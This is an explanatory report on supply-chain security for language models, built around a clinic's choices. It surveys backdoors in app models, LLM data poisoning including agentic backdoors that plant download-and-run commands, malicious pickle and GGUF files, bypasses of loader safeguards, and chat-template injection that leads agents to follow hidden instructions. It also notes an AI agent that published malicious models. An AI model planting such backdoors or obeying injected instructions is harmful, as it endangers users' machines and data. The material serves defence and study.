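After the download, the app should keep the model in its internal storage, which other apps normally can't write to, and check the hash again when it loads the model. *DeepPayload*, by Li and colleagues, points out that some apps keep models in shared storage, where a malicious app on the same device could find and replace them.

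### Models that belong to the operating system

In the fourth arrangement, the vendor doesn't supply the model. On Android, apps can use Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, through a system service called AICore. According to a guide by Luciq, a company that makes tools for app developers, the device downloads the model the first time an app sends AICore a request to prepare it. A vendor that relies on AICore has no model file of its own, so it has no hash to give the clinic.

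Apple devices contain far more models than their users are likely to suspect. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) counted 320 model files on a virtual iPhone running iOS 26.1. Among other things, they sort text messages, predict battery charging, turn text into speech and rank search results.

Some models come with the operating system, in a read-only part of the disk. The device checks a cryptographic seal over this part each time it starts. Other models arrive separately, either on demand or through a mechanism that lets Apple try out different variants, so the system's version number doesn't fully identify the models. On the test device, the text-message filter for Brazilian Portuguese at first failed to load because one of its parts hadn't been downloaded yet. It worked in a later session, once that part had arrived.

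To test whether anything besides the seal protects the weights, the researchers overwrote 16 bytes in the weight file of a model that decides whether to group a user's events or show the most recent one. The model's answer changed on seven of eight test inputs and became a tie on the eighth. They found no check of individual weight files when a model loads.

Agyemang and colleagues could make the edit only because they had jailbroken the device (removed Apple's restrictions) and then suspended the seal. An intruder with administrator rights on an ordinary iPhone could read the models but could not write to that part of the disk. Restarting the test device restored the original behaviour. So the seal works well against everyone except an attacker who controls how the device starts. The researchers suggest that a hash check at loading time would have caught all their edits with little overhead.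 They assumed that Apple's own deliveries were authentic, so the study provides no evidence about tampering with the models that arrive separately.

Outsiders can compare these models by unpacking Apple's system images, although ordinary users can't. All 22 files of one model format in the iPad's system had the same SHA-256 hashes as those in the iPhone's.

Even genuine, unaltered system models can give bad results. The researchers wrote ten phishing messages, and the iPhone's message filters labelled eight or nine of them as "transactional", the category for things like orders and reminders. The test was small and recorded only the models' labels, so it doesn't show which messages would have reached a user's inbox.

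### What researchers found inside apps

Most studies have looked at models packed inside Android apps, which are the easiest to collect. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020) covered 46,753 apps from Chinese and US stores, of which 1,468 used machine learning. In 41% of those, the developers had not protected the model. Fairly simple methods recovered models from 66% of the protected apps.

Those researchers copied models. Li, Hua and colleagues (2021), in *DeepPayload*, replaced them. They collected 43,507 apps from Google Play and found 116 that contained a model in one of two common formats. To each model they tried to add a backdoor without any retraining. It had two parts: a small network that looks for a trigger object in the camera image, and some arithmetic that switches the output. If the detector's result *m* is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, the altered model gives

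*m* × (attacker's answer) + (1 − *m*) × (normal answer).

Of the 116 apps, 54 ran normally with the altered model. One of them reads out the value of banknotes to people who can't see them. When the team put a sticker with a hand-written sign on a 20-euro note, the app identified the note as 500 Hungarian forints. VirusTotal, which runs many virus scanners, raised no warning about any of the altered apps.

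To swap a model, the team had to take the app apart and repackage it, which breaks the developer's signature. The attack failed in 34 apps because they had defences against repackaging, such as checking their own signature and shutting down if it had changed. It worked in 54 apps, which ran under a new signature, but Android would normally refuse to install such a copy as an update to the real app. An attacker would have to persuade people to install the copy as a new app, or reach the model another way, such as through the vendor's download server.

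More recent attacks are harder to spot. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps*, searched 38,387 apps and extracted 89 models from 66 of them. They understood 11 of the models well enough to attack, including ones that identify pneumonia and retinal diseases. They converted each model back into a trainable form and retrained it to react to an invisible change in the image, without adding any parts to the model. The backdoor worked on 96.4% of the altered images on average, compared with 83.9% for Li and colleagues' *DeepPayload* method on the same models. Average accuracy on normal images fell slightly, from 91.22% to 91.15%. An inspector who looked for added parts could find the *DeepPayload* backdoor but would miss this one.

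Wider surveys confirm that outsiders can extract many packaged models, but not all. *SoK* (2024) gathered about 210,000 Android apps from 2020 to 2023 and extracted 16,500 models. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of this research, puts the success rate for extraction at 48.81% for all models and 33.83% after removing duplicates. It adds that more advanced methods, which read a model from memory or infer it from signals such as power use, often failed on real apps. Outsiders can also modify many of the models they extract. *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tried to add ownership marks to models that developers had already shipped, and succeeded in 81.14% of 403 apps.

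In all these experiments the researchers altered the models themselves, on their own devices, so the results measure how easily an app accepts an altered model, not how often users receive one. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, draw a similar distinction in their survey of attacks on phone models. Anyone can study and modify a model on a phone they own, but making the modified version run on somebody else's phone is much harder. For the clinic, the vendor's server and app store account are probably more realistic targets than the tablets.

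Wei and colleagues recommend that developers encrypt their models to make such attacks harder. Encryption would also make it harder for the clinic to check the model. If the letters app contains an unencrypted model file, a technician can unpack the APK, compute the file's hash and compare it with the hash of Qwen's published release, but the hash of an encrypted file would not match any published hash.

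### Should the clinic prefer the store?

An app store is the safer route for someone who would never compare a hash. Each app has an account holder who can be held responsible, and the store can refuse or withdraw the app. The store also checks the packaged files automatically. A correction reaches every tablet without the user doing anything, whereas people who downloaded a faulty model from a hub usually have to replace it themselves.

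But automatic updates spread a worse model just as quickly, and the clinic can't pin a version as it could on Hugging Face. Withdrawing an app from the store stops new installations but doesn't by itself remove the model from tablets that already have it or from the vendor's server.

The clinic's main problem is that it may not know when the model has changed. A good test result in January is of little use if the vendor switched models in March. The vendor could solve most of this without the store's help by showing the model's name, version and hash in the app's settings and announcing changes in advance. If the vendor won't, the clinic is better off with an app whose model changes only when the app's version number does. This rules out apps that use Apple's separate asset packs and most apps that fetch their own models, unless the vendor has built the model's hash into the app.

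## Does training a model locally settle where it came from?

The clinic's third route is to train a model itself. Suppose it downloads Qwen3-8B, trains it further on 20,000 of its own past referral letters and runs the result on its own server. The finished model never passes through a hub, a store or a vendor, so none of them can replace it. But the clinic contributed only the letters and some settings, and almost everything else in the model came from other people.

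### What "trained locally" can mean

Training from scratch starts with random weights. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens of text per weight, so a model the size of Qwen3-8B would need about 164 billion tokens. The clinic's letters, at 500 tokens each, total 10 million tokens. The clinic would have to take the rest from the public web, and probably rent the computers as well.

Fine-tuning, with or without an adapter, starts with someone else's trained weights. Merging combines the weights of two or more existing models, for example by averaging them, and needs no training data.

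Some apps, such as keyboards that learn their owner's vocabulary, also train a small model on the user's device. The app maker supplies the starting weights and the training code. In a variant called federated learning, the devices send their weight changes to a server, which combines them and sends everyone the new model. Each user then also depends on the server and all the other users.

| Procedure | Starting weights | Data | Software | Hardware and people with access |
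|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | random | mostly the public web | outside libraries, own or copied code | often a cloud provider; own staff |
| Fine-tuning | a downloaded model | own letters, sometimes bought or public data | outside libraries, often a copied script | own or rented machine; own staff |
| Merging | two or more downloaded models | none | an outside merging tool | an ordinary server; own staff |
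| On users' devices | the app maker's model | the user's; with federated learning, other users' too | the app maker's | the user's device; the app maker's staff |

Nobody can count the models that organisations keep to themselves, but most are probably derivatives, because training from scratch is expensive. Câmara (2026) argues in *Inherited Weights* that even most models announced as "national" or "sovereign" are foreign models adapted with a little local data. He gives no count, and his company develops a competing design.

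Public derivatives are built on very few base models. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) found that Qwen's share of new fine-tuned models and adapters on Hugging Face rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. They counted only derivatives whose publishers named a base from a list of about 1,500 well-known language models. Alibaba says Qwen has more than 300,000 derivatives (Fortune, 2026). A fault in one popular Qwen release could therefore affect many models with other names.

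The base model may itself be derived from another model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped the recorded parents of 1.86 million models. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants, and the family spanned five generations. Model descriptions tended to get shorter from parent to child, so a clinic that starts from a great-grandchild of Granite may find little information about the changes made between the two. If the base is a merged model, the clinic would have to trace several parents.

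### What a derivative takes from its base

Most of the information in a fine-tuned model comes from its base model. According to Câmara, the fine-tuned model also inherits, along with the weights, the base model's tokenizer, cultural assumptions, memorised training text, licence and any backdoors.

Câmara ran the same legal text, in 31 languages, through several tokenizers. Qwen 2.5's tokenizer used 5.15 times as many tokens for Hindi as for English. Fine-tuning the model on a clinic's letters in Hindi would not change that, so the model would still run more slowly and have room for less text than it would in English.

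The Llama 3.1 licence requires anyone who distributes a derivative model to begin its name with "Llama". Laufer and colleagues found that licences tend to become more permissive over successive generations of models, sometimes in conflict with the parent's terms. The clinic should therefore read the original base model's licence as well as the one on the model it downloads.

Some problems in a derivative don't come from its parent. Of the flagged models that Nguyen and colleagues studied, 3,765 had a named parent, but for only 57 of these did the parent also have a warning. Some of the other parents may not have been scanned. The warnings also concern a model's files and structure, and that kind of scan can't detect behaviour that the parent learned from its training data.

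### How little poisoned data is enough?

In data poisoning, an attacker plants examples in the training data so that the model learns a behaviour the attacker chose. Since developers train on text from the public web, the attacker may not need access to the developers' computers.

Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters instead. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into their data. They trained 72 models in total, including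 repeats and runs with different amounts of clean text.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The team measured the backdoor's effect using perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably worse text.

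With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was over 200 at every model size, while 100 documents didn't work. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but no more poisoned documents were needed to attack it. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training tokens.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The team trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse, or 90 examples in a set of 24,500, was enough for over 90% success. The clinic therefore can't count on its 20,000 genuine letters to cancel the effect of a few hundred planted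 ones. Anyone who can add files to the folder of past letters could try to plant them.

The 250 figure has limits, though. Gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the team chose it partly because it can be measured without further training. No model tested had more than 13 billion weights. The study didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. The team also put the documents straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker has to get them past the developer's filters.

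Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how hard that last step is. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4% of them. In saved copies, they replaced the comments with planted text and ran the pages through the text extraction and filters behind an open training dataset. About 71.9% of the comments survived extraction, and 5.5% of those survived the filters. An attempt on a random page would therefore succeed with a probability of

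0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013.

An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data, and automated posting makes that feasible. Real websites may block more comments than the simulation allowed for, and other developers' filters may be stricter or looser.

More dangerous behaviour seems to need far more poisoned data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens. They planted documents stating in ordinary prose that a certain kind of file path calls for a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. They then gave the models three rounds of clean training, which turned them into agents able to operate a computer.

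For 92.7% of requests that contained such a path, the largest model produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts, so the rate for a single attempt would be lower. The poison made up 0.1% of the data, or roughly 500,000 documents. When the trigger was a string of rare characters, the rate was 10.5%, and in a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents it was 1.4%. So 250 documents is not a threshold for every kind of backdoor.

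Adding clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B trained only on these lists, which contained no German, never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 lists that Qwen3-8B had written for other users without the German instruction, the copy trained on the combined data answered 72% of questions from "Michael" in German and none from anyone else.

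Clarke and colleagues propose a simple explanation. Suppose the model's tendency to use German is a sum, with *a* added when the task is a number list and *b* added when the user is Michael. The poisoned examples have both features, so they only determine *a* + *b*. The clean examples show that *a* is close to zero, so *b* must account for the German. The model therefore also uses German when Michael asks an ordinary question.

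That experiment relied on a model learning from a copy of itself, but a similar effect appeared with bird names taken from an old book. A clinic that buys practice letters to add to its own may see nothing wrong if it tests the bought letters by training a model on them alone. A backdoor may appear only after the clinic mixes in its own clean letters.

### Does fine-tuning clean up the base?

If Qwen3-8B did contain a backdoor, the clinic might hope that training on thousands of genuine letters would remove it. Further training does sometimes weaken planted behaviour a great deal. Graf and colleagues trained models on text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Citroen over Renault. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, the preference for the favoured company rose by 19 percentage points. After clean fine-tuning, it differed from that of an unpoisoned model by only 2.6 points.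 Souly and colleagues also saw a backdoor that switches the model's language fade slowly under continued clean training.

Other backdoors survive local training. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a model revealed the deployer's hidden instructions when the input reached a certain length. After the researchers fine-tuned it on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by topic, the attack still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one made from a clean base, so its accuracy would have given its owner no reason to suspect it. The command backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted survived all three rounds of clean training.

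The effect of model size is also unclear. Larger models kept less of the planted preference in Graf's experiments and more of the planted command in Hu's. The teams planted different behaviours and trained the models differently afterwards, so neither trend reliably predicts how much the clinic's 8-billion-weight model would keep.

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) offers a way to think about why results vary. Let *L* measure how badly the model performs the planted behaviour, so that a low *L* means a strong backdoor. After one small step of clean training,

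*L*(after) ≈ *L*(before) − *η* (*g*<sub>clean</sub> · *g*<sub>backdoor</sub>),

where *η* is the size of the step and each *g* is a gradient, the direction in the weights that matters for that task. If the two gradients point in similar directions, clean training strengthens the backdoor. If they point in opposite directions, it weakens the backdoor, and if they are unrelated, little changes. A backdoor that starts out strong also has more to lose before it stops working. The clinic can't calculate any of this in advance, because it doesn't know what the backdoor is.

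An adapter can at most mask a backdoor in the base model, and switching the adapter off restores the original behaviour. In a merged model, every parent contributes to the final weights, so the clinic would have the same worry about each of them. Fine-tuning can't replace checking the base model, and searching weights for hidden behaviour is itself difficult.

### Compromised training software

Training also runs a lot of outside code that has access to the data and the weights. In December 2022, an attacker compromised the "nightly" versions of PyTorch, one of the main libraries for training models. These versions, which developers use to try out the latest changes, needed a package called torchtriton. PyTorch kept that package on its own server, but the installation tool gave priority to PyPI, the public catalogue of Python packages. The attacker uploaded a package with the same name to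 PyPI, and people who installed the nightly version on Linux between 25 and 30 December got that one instead.

When a program loaded it, the package collected passwords and keys from the system's settings, login keys, and the first 1,000 files in the user's home folder that were smaller than about 100 kB, and sent them to an outside server. If the clinic had trained its model that week with its letters in the home folder as small text files, the package could have sent out patient records without changing the model. The stable versions of PyTorch were not affected. The PyTorch team removed the dependency, switched to a package with a new name, and registered that name on PyPI so that nobody else could take it.

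In a more recent attack, on 30 April 2026, attackers published versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 of PyTorch Lightning, a library that simplifies training with PyTorch, as ordinary releases. According to *Malicious PyTorch Lightning update hits AI supply chain security* (Paganini, 2026), importing the package ran hidden code that downloaded further software to steal credentials. Those credentials could include a publisher's write tokens for a hub.

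Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* says the attackers had taken over the publisher's account, but Lightning said in May that the cause was still under investigation. In the same advisory, which OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026) reproduces, Lightning told users to replace all credentials, rebuild affected machines from a clean state and stay on version 2.6.1.

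Neither PyTorch nor Lightning described any tampering with models. But code that runs during training could alter the letters or the weights, and the clinic would then save the altered model as its own.

A lockfile with the hash of a known good version would have blocked both attacks. It would not have protected someone who created it on 30 April and recorded the hash of 2.6.2. If the clinic trains on a machine with no internet connection, malicious code can't send the letters out of the building, but it could still damage the model.

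### What the clinic gains

The clinic mainly gains knowledge of the data. It can read the letters, see who wrote them and remove any it doubts, which it can't do for the text Qwen was trained on. Automatic searches can help, but they miss things. *SAGE* (2026) compares training images with a few that people have already confirmed as clean or poisoned. In one test with 250 poisoned images, it removed 187 images on average, of which 126 were poisoned. An organisation needs to hold the training data to run such a search.

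Local training also gives the clinic custody of the finished files, so it decides who can write to them and when to replace them. The clinic should protect the model about as carefully as the letters, because a language model can memorise parts of its training text, including patients' details.

Finally, the clinic can repeat the work. Souly and colleagues benefited from being able to do this in some of their experiments with Pythia, an open model whose developers had published the code, many intermediate checkpoints (copies saved during training) and the state of the training program. The team could restart Pythia's training halfway through, add poisoned data and observe the effect without paying for a full run.

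The clinic can do the same on a small scale if it keeps a record. Suppose it trains an adapter for Qwen3-8B, merges it into the base and compresses the result to 4 bits. The minimum record would look like this:

| What to record | The clinic's entry | A question it can answer later |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Qwen/Qwen3-8B, its commit hash and the SHA-256 hash of every file, including the tokenizer and chat template | Does a new warning about Qwen3-8B concern the files we used? |
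| Data | a hash of each letter and of the full list, with the letters' source and any deletions or edits | Did somebody add or change letters before training? |
| Code | the commit hash of the training, merging and compression scripts | Did the script leave out some letters? |
| Software environment | a lockfile with every package's version and hash, plus the graphics driver's version | Did we use PyTorch Lightning 2.6.2? |
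| Settings | learning rate, number of passes through the letters, batch size, adapter size and random seed | Why did the second training run turn out worse? |
| Checkpoints | hashes of the saved adapters, the merged model and the 4-bit file, with the training state | When did a strange behaviour first appear? |

The clinic should also record who started the training and who had access to the machine, including the provider if the machine is rented. It should make the record as it works, since it may be impossible to reconstruct the exact letters or package versions a year later. It should also keep a copy somewhere the training machine can't write to, so that malicious code on that machine can't alter it.

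To repeat the training, the clinic has to keep the hashed files, including the software packages, as well as the hashes. If it later has to erase a patient's letter, it can still use the separate hashes to confirm that the remaining letters are unchanged, but it can no longer repeat exactly the same training.

Even with all the files, a second run may not produce identical weights. Graphics cards can add numbers in a different order each time, which causes tiny rounding differences that grow during training. So the clinic should run both models on the same test notes and compare the letters. A large difference would be a reason to look for a changed input. If the letters are similar, that would support the record, though both models would have any backdoor that was already in the base model.

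The record is mainly for the clinic's own use. A list of hashes isn't enough to prove a training history to an outsider, who would still have to trust that the clinic recorded it honestly.

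## Can loading a model file run an attacker's code?

Whichever route the clinic takes, a program opens a model file and builds a working network from it. With some files, an attacker's code can run during this step, before the model is used. The risk depends on the serialization format (the way a program writes a model to a file) and on the software that reads the file.

### Why a pickle is a program

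Python, the language of most machine-learning software, has a built-in method called pickle for saving objects to a file. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reports that PyTorch adopted pickle for models in 2018 and much of the field followed. Pickle is popular because it can save almost anything a Python program holds in memory, including objects that combine data with functions.

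A pickle file stores instructions for rebuilding an object rather than the object itself, and a small interpreter inside Python carries them out one by one. For a harmless model, the instructions are roughly to take some numbers, fetch the function that makes a tensor (a block of numbers), call it, and store the result as the first layer.

The same instructions can fetch and call any other function, including one that runs operating-system commands. An attacker can therefore write a file that runs a command of their choice, with the access rights of the user who loads it. The file can then build a normal model, so the user may notice nothing.

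*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes a Hugging Face repository from March 2026, LQCTestingSpace/lqc_model, that was presented as a Qwen2 model. The model should have had about 300 MB of weights, but the file was 10.2 kB. It contained a single call, which connected the user's machine to the attacker's server and gave the attacker a command line on the user's machine. The repository had 108 downloads in three days, and none of the hub's scanners raised a warning.

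PyTorch has a setting, "weights only", that prevents this. It replaces the normal interpreter with a restricted one that builds only tensors and simple values such as numbers and text, and blocks all other imports. Loading a file that contains an instruction to fetch the command function produces an error. The setting has been on by default since PyTorch 2.6, but users are still exposed if they have an older version or switch the setting off because a file won't load.

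With the restriction on, the file can no longer supply the network's design, so the user needs program code from somewhere else. For Qwen3-8B, a standard library provides it. Digregorio and colleagues point out that if the code comes from the same stranger as the weights, the user faces the same risk from the code file.

### What other formats can carry

| Format | What the file holds | How it can cause harm |
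|---|---|---|
| Pickle | instructions for rebuilding any Python object | the instructions can call any function |
| Keras archive | weights and a text description of the network, sometimes with Python code | the description can name functions for the loader to call, if the loader's checks fail |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | weights and a graph of operations | some ordinary operations can read files or contact other computers |
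| ONNX | weights and a graph of operations from a limited list | code execution is unlikely, unless the user adds outside libraries of operations |
| safetensors | tensors with their names, shapes and positions | the file has no instructions to run, but the model may need code from elsewhere |
| GGUF | weights, settings, tokenizer and chat template | the template can add hidden instructions to the conversation; unused space can hold a program |

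A Keras archive describes the network in JSON, a text format, and the loader turns the names in that text into working Python objects. The safety of loading the archive therefore depends on which names the loader accepts.

SavedModel files can do harm without any Python code. Zhu and colleagues showed in 2025 that an attacker could combine TensorFlow's own operations to leak files or gain access to the machine while the model was running. A scanner can't reject every model that contains those operations, because legitimate models use them too.

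ONNX allows much less, because its graph uses a limited set of mathematical operations. The documentation of scikit-learn, a library for simpler kinds of models, calls it the most secure option. The restriction also means that many scikit-learn models can't be converted to ONNX, and the format suits running a model better than training it further.

Loading a safetensors file mostly means copying numbers to the right places. Düzgün notes that the loader also rejects any file that contains more bytes than its tensors need, so an attacker can't append a program. An attacker can still hide a program in the weights by changing their least significant digits, as a research project called EvilModel did in 2021. But loading the model doesn't extract or start that program, so the attacker would need other software on the machine to do it.

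All of this assumes that the loader works as intended. A malformed file can exploit a programming error in the loader, whatever the format.

### Settings called "safe"

Digregorio and colleagues compared how five frameworks (PyTorch, TensorFlow, Keras, scikit-learn and XGBoost) save and load models, and what five hubs do to protect their users. Hugging Face documented scanning, but Kaggle Models, TensorFlow Hub and Keras Hub did not, and PyTorch Hub downloads a repository from GitHub and runs its loading code without any check.

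Most of the frameworks either used a format that can run code by design or protected users by leaving part of the model out of the file. Two tools were presented as both secure and able to save a complete model: Keras, with its "safe mode" setting, and Skops, a Hugging Face library for saving scikit-learn models. The researchers studied the source code of both and found six previously unknown flaws, three in each, all of which let a model file run arbitrary code.

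The first Keras flaw was in how the loader looked up the parts of the network. A model's description could name an ordinary Python function in place of a layer, and Keras would call it. Keras's developers responded by accepting names only from a short list of trusted modules, most of them part of Keras. The team then built a model that called one of Keras's internal functions to switch off safe mode and another to load a second, unrestricted model. The third flaw was simple to exploit, because Keras ignored safe mode without warning when a user loaded a file in its older HDF5 format.

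Skops shows the user a list of unfamiliar components in a file and loads them only if the user approves. In two of the flaws, the list was based on one part of the file while the loader used another. A user could approve what looked like a whole number and so let the file reach a dangerous function. The third flaw was in a feature that writes a model's description page. If the file wasn't in the Skops format, the feature opened it as a pickle without warning the user.

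The developers of both tools fixed all six flaws. But when the researchers reported the HDF5 flaw, Google's security team replied that it no longer treated safe mode as a security boundary. In a private exchange about one of the Keras flaws, the team also wrote that "loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code". Many users also update slowly. After Keras released the version that fixed the first flaw, versions from 2023 still had more downloads than most newer ones.

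To measure trust in these settings, the team surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models. It showed them short programs that differed only in one setting and asked them to rate from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would be running each one.

| Setting | Average comfort, off → on | People worried about malicious code, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Keras "safe mode" | 4.5 → 7.8 | 44 → 8 |
| PyTorch "weights only" | 5.9 → 7.0 | 28 → 13 |

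It is reasonable to feel somewhat safer with either setting, because both block the simplest attacks. But safe mode reassured participants more, even though PyTorch's setting allows far less. The name "safe mode" may be one reason. Another may be that participants knew PyTorch's setting would require them to get the network's code separately, which is a risk of its own. The team recruited a small sample through social media and professional contacts, so the exact numbers may not hold for developers in general.

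### Code shipped beside the weights

Some models come with their own Python files because a settings file can't describe a method that the standard library doesn't contain. Siddiq and colleagues give the example of a new method for giving a network each word's position in a sentence. They found about 45,000 repositories with custom code across five platforms.

The "trust remote code" option is supposed to let the user decide whether this code runs. In 2026, researchers found several ways to run it with the option off.

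One such vulnerability was in Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for language models. Underhill (2026), in *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution*, reports that the library copied every field in a model's config.json into its internal settings, including private ones. One private setting selects a kernel, a fast routine for the graphics card, and could be set to a repository on the hub. The library then downloaded Python code from that repository and ran it without warning. Even a config.json as small as Qwen3-8B's, which is 728 bytes, could have contained the setting needed for the attack.

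The vulnerable versions had about 232 million downloads before the fix. The number of exposed machines was lower, because the attack worked only where an optional package called "kernels" was installed, and automated systems often download the same library many times.

The security company Zafran found three similar flaws in diffusers, a Hugging Face library for models that generate images. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, traces all three to the library checking for custom code at one point and loading it at another. In one case, when the user left an optional setting blank, the library turned the blank into a file name. If the repository contained a file with that name, the library ran it without having checked for it.

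Another flaw was that the library downloaded the model's settings twice. An attacker who changed them in the roughly 0.3 seconds between the downloads could get unchecked code to run. Timing the change to affect one particular user would be hard, but someone who controls a popular repository could keep making brief changes until one affected somebody. Requesting a fixed commit should prevent this attack, since both downloads then come from the same snapshot, but it would not have prevented the attack with the blank setting.

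Hugging Face released a corrected version of diffusers on 1 May 2026 that performs the check when the code loads. The Skops flaws had a similar cause, since the software approved one thing and ran another.

The malicious models that JFrog caught an AI agent publishing in November 2026 combined several of these methods. According to ThreatRoundup, the fake Llama model could attack in three ways:

- its configuration pointed to malicious Python files, which run if the user turns on "trust remote code";
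- two pickle files carried the same program, which PyTorch 2.6 and later versions block by default;
- its chat template tried to break out of the template software and run commands, which Transformers prevents but some model servers do not.

A user with current software and default settings would have been safe from all three. The agent's second model contained only code and no weights, so the hub's pickle scanner had nothing to examine and no warning appeared.

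Both models collected passwords and access keys and uploaded them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. A firewall that lets a server download models from Hugging Face could easily miss this, because the stolen data goes to the same site. ThreatRoundup advises companies to let such servers download from Hugging Face but not upload to it. The only known victim was the agent's own machine. Fourteen seconds after the upload, a test run sent the agent's API key and database password to the public repository.

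### Attacks through GGUF files

The GGUF format has no place for Python code, and common programs such as llama.cpp run its chat template in a restricted engine that can't reach the operating system. In 2024, though, researchers found that llama-cpp-python, a Python version of llama.cpp, ran templates without restrictions, so a malicious template could take over the machine. The developers fixed that, but a template can still add hidden text to the conversation, because templates are designed to add text.

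Fogel and colleagues studied this kind of attack in the laboratory, using altered templates to make models give wrong answers on cue. They also tested agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a web browser. In one set of simulated tasks, the agent received a hidden instruction to do something the user hadn't asked for. When the trigger phrase was present, GPT-OSS-20B followed the instruction in 69% of cases, Mistral-8B in 61% and Qwen3-8B in 19%. Without it, the rate was at most 0.8% for every model.

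Qwen's lower figure offers the clinic little reassurance, because in most of the failed attacks Qwen didn't refuse but either concentrated on the user's task or used up its allotted text while still reasoning. Defences that mark or filter outside content made almost no difference, because the template adds its instruction before the agent reads that content. In a second set of tasks, one defence reduced the attack success rate against Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but it also stopped the agent from completing any ordinary task.

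All five of the malicious models that Düzgün found on Hugging Face in November 2026 used this method. Three, from an account called timdedid, targeted coding agents. When the user's message contained a trigger phrase, the template added a fake system instruction to download and run a script, which a model that can only chat cannot do. The phrase was "What is", according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model File* (2026), so almost any user would eventually have triggered it.

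The other two were the Mir2k models, with their hidden Windows trojan of about 11 MB. A GGUF file begins with a table that gives the position of every tensor, and the attacker put the trojan after the last tensor. In one model, half a megabyte of filler followed the trojan, so a scanner that examined only the end of the file would have missed it. In the other, the attacker had compressed the trojan, which removed the byte patterns that antivirus programs look for.

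Loading these files did not start the trojan, because the user had to copy and run the command that the template made the model print. The article's title refers to more than 2,400 "victims", but that is the number of downloads. The number of infected machines is unknown, since some people will have downloaded a model twice, used it on a computer without Windows, or ignored the command.

A malicious template is easy to see once someone looks, unlike changes to the weights. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that extracts the template from a GGUF file and compares it line by line with the original publisher's. Many organisations change templates for good reasons, so a difference doesn't prove an attack, but an added block that searches the user's message for a phrase would be very suspicious.

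Hubs could do much of this work for their users. In April 2026, the 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face contained only 3,130 different templates, so it seems feasible to review each one once and then review new ones as they appear. Fogel and colleagues reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally, but neither had committed to a fix when the study appeared.

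### Scanners that read the file

A static scanner examines a file without running it. Most static scanners use a denylist of dangerous functions and raise a warning if a pickle fetches one of them. This can miss an attack because Python's libraries contain many functions that call a dangerous one indirectly, such as those that measure how fast code runs by running it.

Liu and colleagues searched for such substitutes and found 133. The best scanner they tested missed 89% of them. They also found 22 ways common libraries load a pickle, such as from inside a compressed archive, and existing scanners missed 19 of these completely. Some malformed files crashed a scanner but still opened in the real loader. The LQCTestingSpace model used one of the published methods, an old PyTorch archive format.

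Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their own attack files to Hugging Face, with its permission, several weeks after the flaws became public. The site labelled two of the Skops attacks "Safe" because none of its scanners supported the format and it treated the absence of a warning as a good result. It gave the label "Unsafe" to harmless Keras models that contained a small piece of custom code. One scanner relied on the file's extension, so it flagged a malicious pickle with the usual extension but reported "not a pickle" when the same file ended in .skops.

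Some tools analyze what the code does instead of only looking for names. MalHug, by Zhao and colleagues, extracts suspicious code from model files and dataset scripts and traces how data moves through it. It identified 91 malicious models among more than 705,000 on Hugging Face.

An allowlist instead permits only functions known to be necessary. An attacker can't get past it by replacing a familiar dangerous function with an obscure one, because neither is on the list. PickleBall, by Kellas and colleagues, builds a separate allowlist for each library by analysing the library's source code to find which functions a given kind of model needs. It blocks everything else when the model is loaded. It stopped all 84 malicious models in the team's test set, but also refused 51 of the 252 harmless ones. Users may turn the protection off if about one in five harmless models won't load.

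### Running the model under observation

Ali and Case built ModelShield, a tool that loads and runs a model in an isolated process. A program must make a system call to the operating system whenever it opens a file, starts another program or uses the network. ModelShield records these calls and works out which ones the model caused, even when the model starts other programs.

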